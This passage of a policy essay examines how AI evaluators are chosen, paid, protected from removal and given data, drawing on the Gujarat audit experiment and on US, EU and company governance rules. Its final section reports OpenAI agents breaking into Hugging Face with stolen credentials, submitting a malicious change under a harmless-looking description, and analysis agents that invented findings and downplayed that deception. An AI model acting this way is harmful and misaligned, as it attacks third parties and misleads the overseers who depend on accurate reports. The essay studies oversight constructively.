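- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

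Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings were over it. Auditors had reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, but only 19 per cent of the repeat readings fell in that range. They were apparently inventing figures that would not attract attention. Their fees also suggest this, since plants paid 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

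Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still placed 39 per cent of particulate readings just below the limit, while 14 per cent of the repeat readings fell there. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

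Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, they still found more truthful reporting at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement came at least partly from the same firms responding to different incentives, not just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together, so the Gujarat experiment cannot show whether random assignment alone makes auditors honest. They think the parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could take a bribe on top of the higher fee. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks. If the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements, a randomly assigned auditor might still skip them. Some evidence from outside the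 experimental comparison also suggests that the accuracy bonus helped in its own right.

Research on credit ratings, which Duflo and colleagues cite, bears more directly on renewal. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This is what one would expect if the hope of future fees makes raters lenient, though the study was not an experiment and such companies may differ in other ways.

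### How far the result carries over to AI

The Gujarat checks worked because a second team could measure pollution in the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the results. A second team could also rerun the first team's tests on an AI model, which would expose skipped tests or made-up results. But the second team couldn't so easily show that the first had chosen the wrong tests, and two competent teams might reasonably disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A bonus for matching the second team's results could then encourage evaluators to agree with each other rather than look for something new.

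The regulator in Gujarat could also act on a bad report by closing a plant or cutting off its water and electricity. About a tenth of the plants had lost their utilities at least once in the year before the experiment. The plants had good reason to clean up once they expected truthful reports. An AI laboratory has less reason to change anything if nobody can act on the evaluator's findings.

The audits in Gujarat also had a lot of room for improvement. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed beforehand that the old audits were unreliable, and both plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. I know of no comparable evidence about the organisations that test AI models. If they are lenient, they are more likely to soften a borderline finding. I would expect changes in how AI evaluators are appointed and paid to have an effect in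 the same direction, but probably a smaller one.

### Who chooses under current rules

Under the EU AI Act, some high-risk systems need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to check products against European law. Article 31 requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. They may not offer consultancy that would compromise their judgement. But where Article 43 requires this assessment for biometric systems, the provider can generally choose any notified body. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, a public authority assesses it instead. For the other uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and public benefits, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body.

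In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's safety requirements.

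The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's results. The Act does not define "financial interest", but since it allows fees, the phrase presumably means something like owning shares. The ban mentions the auditing organisation but not its staff, who may come from AI companies and still own shares in them. The Act's only explicit requirement for individuals is that the report describe any conflicts of interest.

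A developer who drops an auditor over a critical report has arguably made future payments depend on the results, but only on a generous reading of the Act. The developer could also give another reason for the change, and the Act doesn't require it to give one at all. The Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a developer's first failure to have an independent audit and up to $3 million for later ones, but it names no penalty for an auditor who files a false clean report. In the invented example, the penalty had to exceed 6,000. Here, the deterrent would have to come from other laws or the risk to the auditor's reputation.

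California passed two laws in September 2026 that deal more with auditors than with developers. The first, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", or IVOs. The agency will decide which assessors qualify, and it must have procedures for suspending or removing them, including for conflicts of interest. An IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but not a fee that depends on the result. It must also report each year any changes in its funding that bear on its independence.

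In the Gujarat experiment, the market price of an audit was well below the cost of doing one properly, because plants were paying for a document rather than a measurement. This gives some reason to worry about market rates. A rule that ties fees to the cost of the necessary tests would be safer.

SB 813 does not require any company to hire an IVO. Under an earlier draft, if an IVO-certified AI product injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a case but not conclusive. This change weakens the incentive to hire an IVO, but it also makes a lenient certificate less valuable.

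The second law creates a register of auditors. According to the official summary on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. They may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if they have a relationship with it that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove offenders from the register. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Without that ban, an auditor can seek a job there as soon as the audit ends, so the law does little to stop the hope of a job from influencing her work.

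| | Who decides which assessors qualify | Who picks among them | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, notified bodies | A national authority | Usually the provider | Normally the provider |
| Illinois | The Act sets general standards, but no agency approves auditors | The developer | The developer |
| California | A state agency | The company, if it wants an assessment | Normally the company |

All of these laws try to keep out unsuitable assessors, but they do much less to stop a company from choosing the most lenient of the suitable ones and dropping any who prove strict. A proposal from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, has a similar gap. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, Anthropic wants the law to require evaluators who have no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts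 of interest. It would help if the law specified whether hoping for next year's contract counts as a "major" conflict.

### Who pays evaluators in 2026

Many of the organisations that test the most advanced models are small nonprofits. The best known is probably METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). In its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR asked for funding for all its main lines of work. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, CNBC (2026) reports, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of AI models, announced a $40 million funding round, also in August 2026.

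METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, so no laboratory can pressure it by withholding a fee. It took no payment from OpenAI for its August investigation of how the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But METR does accept access to models from laboratories, along with free tokens, the units in which they charge for use. Its website lists three assessments made without any company's involvement, all of Chinese models that anyone can download. It made the rest with the developer's cooperation.

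The prospect of losing access can therefore influence an evaluator in the same way as the prospect of losing the fee in the invented example. An evaluator who takes no money from the laboratory may still value access to its next model at 500, because without it she has nothing to publish and less to show her donors. If an honest but harsh report carries a 60 per cent risk of losing that access, her expected loss is the same 300. Donations reduce her dependence on fees, but the laboratory still controls whether she can evaluate its next model. Anyone judging her independence would also want to know who the donors are and whether they have money in AI companies.

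In September Anthropic announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and fund their evaluation work directly because it considered the work urgent. It also said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". A firm of Accenture's size can survive the loss of one contract more easily than a small nonprofit can. But it also has more services to sell, and the hope of selling them can make it just as reluctant to offend a client. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, also earned millions from consulting for Enron before fraud brought the company down.

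Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor must also ask whether her business will "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, fears that evaluators who depend on the laboratories would start "rubber-stamping" without government oversight. Fathom sponsored SB 813 and helped draft a federal bill with a similar scheme, so he has a stake in that solution, but the incentive he describes is real. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 does not settle who should pay.

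### Taking the choice away from the developer

A common fund could pay assessors on behalf of the industry. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at about $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Two contributions at the top of that range would exceed what METR raised in a recent six-month period, so money need not be the main obstacle.

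Who selects the assessor matters as much as who pays. If companies paid into a fund but each still picked its own assessor, a strict assessor could lose her client, as she does now. Even if the fund chose, the companies might jointly prefer lenient assessors, since stricter testing would slow all of them down, and they could threaten to stop contributing. This is more of a concern under Koivula and Tlaie's proposal, because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start the fund. A compulsory levy would be less vulnerable to that threat. Illinois already charges large AI developers a share of what the state spends on administering its law, so the legislature could fund audits similarly.

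A public body could also appoint the assessors itself. It would answer to voters rather than shareholders, though it might favour domestic companies. A lottery leaves less room for favouritism of either kind. A register provides the list from which an appointer or a lottery can draw. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate that running an earlier version of California's register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

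One objection to these arrangements is that very few people can do the work. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were active in the sample. If only three organisations can test whether a frontier model could help with a cyberattack, for example, a lottery among a longer list may assign the model to one that will miss the danger. A developer choosing its own tester would at least know which organisations are competent.

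This is a strong objection to a lottery among everyone on a register, but not to one among the three who are competent. A small pool doesn't undermine random assignment, because the auditor is protected as long as her report can't affect the draw. Even if only one organisation qualifies, a public body can assign it so that the developer can't replace it with a worse one. The developer could still suggest which skills the work needs and object to an assessor with ties to a competitor, as long as somebody else decides.

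A shortage of qualified evaluators can help an evaluator if audits are compulsory, because a developer that drops her has trouble finding a replacement. She loses that advantage if audits are voluntary, since the developer can go without one, or if the law defines competence so loosely that a less capable firm qualifies. Illinois asks that an auditor have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, so a general auditing firm might qualify by hiring a few specialists. That would increase the number of eligible auditors, but whether such a firm would find hidden faults depends on the specialists.

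Rotation is harder to reconcile with a shortage. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to leave a company after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in the United Kingdom must. To see the benefit, suppose the 500 in the example consists of five yearly renewals worth 100 each. With a three-year limit, an auditor who writes an adverse report after her first audit puts only two renewals at risk, so the report costs her 0.6 × 200 = 120 instead of 300. An adverse report would cost her 60 after the second audit and nothing after the third.

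These figures cover only one client. A lenient auditor may still attract other companies, which is perhaps why Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting. Rotation also works better when someone else chooses the auditor, because a developer that chooses its own gets a new chance every three years to find a sympathetic one.

Replacing evaluators also reduces competence, as Laux noted, because each new one has to learn the laboratory's systems from scratch. With three competent organisations and a three-year limit, a developer would also run out of new evaluators after nine years. It is uncertain how much detection would suffer. That probably depends on how quickly the technology changes, because losing last year's knowledge matters less if it is already out of date.

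American legislators faced a similar trade-off after Enron. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, supported compulsory rotation of audit firms, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 instead required a change of lead partner every five years. This preserves the firm's knowledge of the client, but also its interest in keeping that client. For AI evaluators, a short overlap between the outgoing and incoming organisations seems preferable, though it would require more staff, who are already scarce.

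Because competent assessors are scarce, I would start by having an outside body assign them, funded by a levy that covers the real cost of testing. I would add rotation only once there are enough of them. Where no outside body exists yet, a laboratory could let a panel it does not control choose among several evaluators, and publish the panel's reasons.

None of this is practical for the caseworker, since no public body could appoint every employee who reviews an algorithm's recommendations. But her manager still chooses who oversees each case when he assigns the files. If he sends the doubtful cases to whoever confirms the algorithm's recommendations fastest, he gets lenient oversight without dismissing anyone. The office could assign files at random among qualified caseworkers and record any that a manager reassigns.

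## Terms of office and removal

An overseer who fears losing her post may soften her findings, even if an outside body chose her at random and pays her fairly. Legislators and companies can use six main protections against this pressure, but most of them do little on their own.

A fixed term sets the date an appointment ends. It spares the overseer having to justify her post at every budget round, and it lets the appointer replace a weak overseer without accusing her of anything. But it protects her only if the appointer can't end it early.

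A removal-for-cause rule lets the appointer dismiss an overseer only on stated grounds, so an unwelcome report is not enough. The law on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, allows the president to remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump dismissed two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. According to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*, he wrote to them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, which is not one of the listed grounds.

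An appointer can interpret a ground for removal, such as neglect of duty, too broadly. If an evaluator spends six months on one difficult model, a laboratory that dislikes her results can call her idle even if she was being thorough. It therefore helps if a body other than the appointer decides on removal. The European Parliament and the Council appoint the European Data Protection Supervisor, who monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, but only the EU's Court of Justice can dismiss the Supervisor early.

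A duty to give reasons makes it harder to dismiss an overseer on a pretext, because she and others can compare the stated reason with her record. The duty is weak if nothing else limits removal. American law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and abuse inside a federal department. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without doing so. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because he could give notice and dismiss them again.

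None of these rules removes the hope of reappointment, which grows stronger as the term runs out. A non-renewable term removes it, but forces out good overseers along with bad ones. An inspector who must leave at 45 will also be thinking about her next employer. Non-renewable terms therefore work best when they are long or when appointees are near the end of their careers.

### The arithmetic of staggered terms

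Staggered terms protect a board or commission rather than its individual members. Because the terms end in different years, a new appointer cannot replace everyone at once.

If a commission has seven members with seven-year terms, and one term ends each year, an appointer who holds office for four years fills four of the seven seats, a majority. With nine members and nine-year terms, the same appointer fills four of the nine seats, and the other five members can outvote those appointees.

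If terms last *T* years and end at regular intervals, an appointer in office for *k* years fills about *k*/*T* of the seats. Keeping that share below half requires terms longer than 2*k* years, which is more than eight years for an appointer who serves four and more than sixteen for one who serves eight.

| Body | Length of term | Seats filled in four years | Seats filled in eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
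| Seven members | 7 years | 4 | 7 |
| Nine members | 9 years | 4 | 8 |
| Three members | 9 years | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| US Federal Reserve Board, seven members | 14 years | 2 | 4 |

Long terms aren't always enough. On the three-member board, a seat opens every three years, so an appointer who takes office just before a vacancy can fill two of the three seats within four years.

The table also assumes that everyone serves a full term. On the nine-member commission, five members would normally outlast an appointer who serves four years. If each has a 5 per cent chance of leaving each year, the chance that all five stay for four years is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. The appointer therefore has a 64 per cent chance of filling a fifth seat and gaining a majority. Legislators can prevent this by letting someone else fill seats that fall vacant early.

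Staggered terms do the least to limit an appointer's control over a board when the appointer stays indefinitely. A founder who runs a company for 20 years can fill every seat on its nine-member safety board twice.

### The overseer whom nobody dismisses

The managers of a laboratory that can dismiss its evaluator at any time might cite ten years without a dismissal as proof that she is independent.

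A record without dismissals proves little, because the most tolerant laboratories and the most intimidating ones can both have one. Suppose 100 laboratories each have one evaluator who has found a serious fault. If managers never punish adverse reports, all 100 evaluators report the fault and none loses her job. If managers dismiss half of those who report, perhaps only 40 evaluators report, and 20 lose their jobs. If managers dismiss everyone who reports and the evaluators know it, none of them reports and again none loses her job.

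It would be more informative to know how often evaluators have kept their posts after reporting something the laboratory wanted to hide. Ten such cases would be good evidence that the current managers tolerate unwelcome reports, but a new chief executive could end that tolerance overnight without changing any rules. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues for a similar reason that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will, even if he never does.

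An unused power to intervene is just as hard to interpret. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the OpenAI nonprofit's control over the company's business "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He may be right, but a company that expects a veto might avoid provoking one. We would need to know whether OpenAI changed or dropped any products because it expected the nonprofit to object before we could tell whether the nonprofit's control is illusory or works as a deterrent.

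### European rulings on early removal

The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted in *Commission v Hungary*, case C-288/12, that the threat of removal alone can compromise an overseer. The case concerned Hungary's data protection commissioner, whose six-year term began in 2008. The Hungarian parliament replaced his office with a new authority and ended his term on 31 December 2011, almost three years early.

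EU law required data protection supervisors to act with "complete independence". Hungary argued that it was free to reorganise its institutions and that the new authority was also independent. In 2014 the Court agreed that a state may change the institution, but held that it must still let the supervisor finish the term unless a ground for removal already set out in law applies. The Court reasoned that if a government could cut terms short at will, supervisors might show "prior compliance" with its wishes. The Commission did not have to prove that the Hungarian commissioner had ever complied in this way. But the ruling came more than two years after he had left, and it did not itself reinstate him.

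Article 38(3) of the GDPR may allow a company to remove its data protection officer through a reorganisation. German law is stricter and allows dismissal only for "just cause", meaning a reason so serious that the employer cannot reasonably keep the officer on. In *Leistritz* (C-534/20), a German engineering company had dismissed its officer within months of the appointment because it was outsourcing its legal and data protection work. The lower German courts found that this did not amount to just cause, and the Federal Labour Court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR permits such a strict rule.

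In 2022 the Court answered that it does, as long as the national rule does not undermine the GDPR's aims. A rule would undermine them if it kept an officer in post who lacked the necessary professional qualities or failed to do the job properly.

*X-FAB Dresden*, case C-453/21, added a second limit in 2023. A semiconductor company had removed its data protection officer because he also chaired the works council, which represents employees. The Court held that national law cannot protect an officer from removal if a conflict of interests prevents them from working independently. Such a conflict exists if the officer's other duties include deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. The Federal Labour Court then upheld his removal.

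The German rule could be a model for protecting an evaluator or a chief reviewer of AI systems. It prevents an employer from disguising a dismissal as a restructuring, while the two limits let the employer remove someone who can't do the work. But the GDPR permits this protection without requiring it, so an officer in another country may have much less.

### A federal AI regulator after *Trump v. Slaughter*

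American law has moved in the opposite direction. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not bar the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had allowed such restrictions. According to the law firm Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, the new rule covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power.

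A federal AI regulator that licensed models, wrote binding rules or fined developers would almost certainly exercise executive power. Congress could give it nine commissioners with staggered nine-year terms, but a new president could dismiss five of them on the first day in office, leaving the president's own side with a majority of the remaining four. The Senate might refuse to confirm replacements, but that would not reinstate the dismissed commissioners.

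The Court left some exceptions. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts named the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as bodies without executive power. On the same day, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss for cause, stay while her case continued. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, explains that the administration had failed to let her argue her case. So where officials are still protected from removal, the procedure can matter as much as the grounds. An AI regulator has little in common with a central bank, however, so it could hardly count on the same treatment.

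Bodies that only investigate and report are a more promising option for Congress. According to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*, Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, is one such agency. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. A similar AI inspectorate could test models and publish the results, but it could not fine a developer or stop a release, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress may not give executive power to an official it can remove.

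States have more freedom to protect overseers from removal. *Slaughter* rests on the president's powers under the federal Constitution, so it doesn't prevent California or Illinois from protecting the head of a state AI agency, although their own constitutions might. Congress can protect a federal overseer from removal or give the overseer substantial power, but it will find it hard to do both.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

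AI companies can design their own protections without these constitutional limits. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up in 2023, has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Their main power is to elect and remove directors through a special Class T share. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly.

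Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. Under the resulting structure, described in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the trust appoints and removes four of the seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold Class F shares, which carry 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Ordinary investors therefore can't take over the board, however many shares they buy.

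The trustees are much less insulated from the founders, who helped choose the first five. Anthropic says that existing trustees now select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". This doesn't give the company a veto, but by commenting on every candidate it could gradually steer the trust towards people it likes. By late October 2026, the trustees were the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, the security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported Stubbs's appointment. Only Shah was among the original five.

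Trustees serve one-year terms and choose who serves next, so a trustee who criticises Anthropic does not need its approval to continue. But a trustee who disagrees with the other trustees can lose their seat within a year.

The trust also loses its majority on the board, four seats out of seven, when one of its seats is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the blogger loops, reports that this was the case on 7 October, before the company went public. Each side had three directors, and the chief executive had the casting vote in a tie.

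The rules for the public company also limit the trust's control of one of its four seats. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust can appoint or remove the seventh director only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The trust and the founders would then each control three seats, and neither could fill the seventh alone.

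The stock exchange normally requires independent directors on the nominating committee. But according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is exempt because a single body, the trust, elects a majority of its board. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee, which gives her a say over the seat that the trust's majority depends on.

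It has never been easy to find out who can change the trust itself. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, noted that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, on terms that Anthropic had not published. Loops found no such mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Anthropic's prospectus later disclosed more, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, concludes from it that the founders can overrule the trust if they act together with employees, who hold a class of shares that votes only on special matters.

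On this evidence, the trust is well protected from outside investors but only partly from the people who run the company. The founders would need some support to override it, which should deter them over a minor dispute. But Anthropic's employees also stand to gain from a successful release, so they may not do much to stop the founders from overriding the trust when it tries to delay one.

That balance will shift when most of the founders have left and their special share lapses. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so anyone trying to elect a new majority will need to win two years in a row. This protects the board from a hostile investor, but it also slows the removal of directors who neglect safety.

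### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Protection from removal may not be enough to keep overseers independent, as OpenAI's directors found in November 2023. Their nonprofit board controlled the business, and no investor could vote them out. They dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes the pressure from Microsoft, the company's main investor. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

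An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than a concern about safety, had led to the dismissal, so the episode is not a clear example of overseers losing their posts over a safety finding. It still shows a kind of pressure that rules on tenure don't block. Nobody had the legal power to remove the directors, but they would have had little left to oversee if the staff had quit.

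In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. It is controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General (2025) set conditions for the change in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's attorney general issued a separate statement. Under the California memorandum, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

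The committee can therefore overrule the chief executive, who normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the two attorneys general obtained. In its view, the most important is that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security.

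These conditions protect the committee's powers better than they protect its members. Because it is a committee of the Foundation's board, the board ordinarily chooses its members. Unless the Foundation's bylaws provide otherwise, the board could replace a member who blocked a release. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company whose release was blocked.

Delaware partly addressed this overlap. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must not serve on the company's board. Zico Kolter, the chair, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of Anthropic's original trustees, joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He attends the company's board as a non-voting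 observer, so OpenAI appears to have met the condition a few weeks before the deadline.

Two such directors may not be enough to control the committee. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI had named four members. If all four were still serving when Christiano joined, only he and Kolter, two of the five members, would be outside the company's board. Requiring a majority of the committee to have no seat on that board would protect the committee better.

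The attorneys general provide some outside protection, because OpenAI must give them advance notice of significant governance changes. This would make it harder to dismantle the committee quietly. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI "by externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders could better judge the committee's independence if OpenAI had to publish every departure from it, along with the reasons and any reply from the person leaving.

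### The case against strong protection

Rules that protect good overseers from removal also protect bad ones. Some appointees turn out to be incompetent, and others grow too close to the companies they watch. An overseer who is hard to remove and approves everything may do more harm than an empty post, because outsiders rely on her approval.

In *Slaughter*, Roberts made a democratic argument against protecting officials from removal. In the passage that Texas Standard quotes, he wrote that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise presidential power. They answer to the president, and the president to the people, only if he can remove them. If a protected regulator makes a serious mistake, voters can't remove her, and they can't fairly blame a president who couldn't remove her either.

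The weight of these objections depends on whether the appointer wants to find faults. Suppose a system has ten serious faults a year. A good overseer catches eight of them and a poor one catches two, and one appointee in five turns out to be poor. If nobody can be removed, overseers catch an average of 6.8 faults a year. A conscientious appointer who could quickly replace the poor ones would raise that average to nearly eight.

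Now suppose the appointer prefers silence, and the threat of dismissal makes good overseers report only four faults. The appointer has no reason to replace the poor ones, so the average falls to 3.6. Protection therefore gains 3.2 faults under a bad appointer and loses 1.2 under a good one, which makes it worth having if the chance of a bad appointer is above roughly 27 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why someone very worried about incompetent overseers may still want to protect overseers from dismissal.

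Protecting overseers from removal can also protect ineffective ones. This objection is weak when a laboratory appoints its own evaluator, because the laboratory has little reason to dismiss one who finds nothing. It is stronger when a public official appoints someone to oversee private companies. A president does not run the laboratories, and voters can punish a president who dismisses a good regulator. But few people will vote on that basis, and a president who wants American companies to win a technological race may also prefer a lenient regulator.

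Good drafting can reduce the drawbacks of protecting overseers from removal. The grounds for removal can include incapacity and persistent neglect, as the Court of Justice effectively required in *Leistritz*, and a neutral body can decide whether they apply. Capture, in which an overseer comes to favour the industry she oversees, is harder to deal with, because she can give a respectable reason for each lenient decision. The surest remedy is a fixed date on which she must leave, which is a good argument against lifetime appointments and for terms only as long as staggered appointments require, such as nine years where the appointer serves four.

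A nine-year term would make little sense for the caseworker, because her office has to move staff as the workload changes. But a rule could require her manager to get agreement from someone outside the team before taking her off oversight work. That person would read a sample of her disputed overrides, including some that turned out to be right.

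## Access to information and the right to publish

Suppose an evaluator has a nine-year term and a salary funded by a public levy, and only a court can dismiss her. The laboratory does not control her job or pay, but it still holds nearly all the information she needs. If its model misbehaved in 20 of 1,000 recorded test runs and she draws 100 recordings at random, she has an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 20. If the laboratory picks the 100, it can leave out all 20, and she will then truthfully report that she found nothing wrong in the 100 recordings she read.

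The laboratory could mislead her without intending to. Its engineers may choose the recordings they think most relevant, but if they have overlooked a fault, they will probably leave out the recordings that reveal it.

Control over publication matters once an overseer has found something. If the laboratory can delete whatever it considers confidential from the public report, her finding may appear only in the private one. The public would then not learn what she concluded, even though she kept her job and did not change her opinion.

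Seven terms of an evaluator's agreement determine most of this:

- Choice of team members: whether the laboratory can reject individuals. It might accept a respected organisation but turn away its most sceptical researcher.
- Systems and code: what the evaluator can open and run herself, and what she has to request.
- Staff interviews: whom she may question, whether she may do so in private, and whether staff may approach her.
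- Time on site: how long she has to follow up what she finds.
- Approval before publication: whether the laboratory can stop a report altogether.
- Redactions: which passages the laboratory can remove from a report it cannot stop.
- Disclosure of redactions: whether she can tell readers that something is missing and whether it matters.

### Six days at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, three outsiders investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their working conditions in unusual detail.

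On 29 July they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. One, requested by OpenAI, was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the company had investigated the attack properly.

The team planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received a broader set of almost 1,200, covering agents that had used a shared message board. They then learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was an agent's name and usually referred to the agent that organised much of the work. They had previously taken it for a phase of a project,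 and a report written after two days would probably have repeated that mistake.

The team could not access OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had made unavailable to its own researchers too. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their dataset covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. Evaluators who depend on a laboratory for data can use this kind of check to find out whether the laboratory has omitted much.

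Reading the data was harder. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working ten hours a day for six days could have read three or four transcripts of that length out of about 1,300.

The team gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent under investigation had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. One analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first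 might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. The speed of their analysis also depended on OpenAI, which limited how much text they could process per minute and raised that limit tenfold over the three visits.

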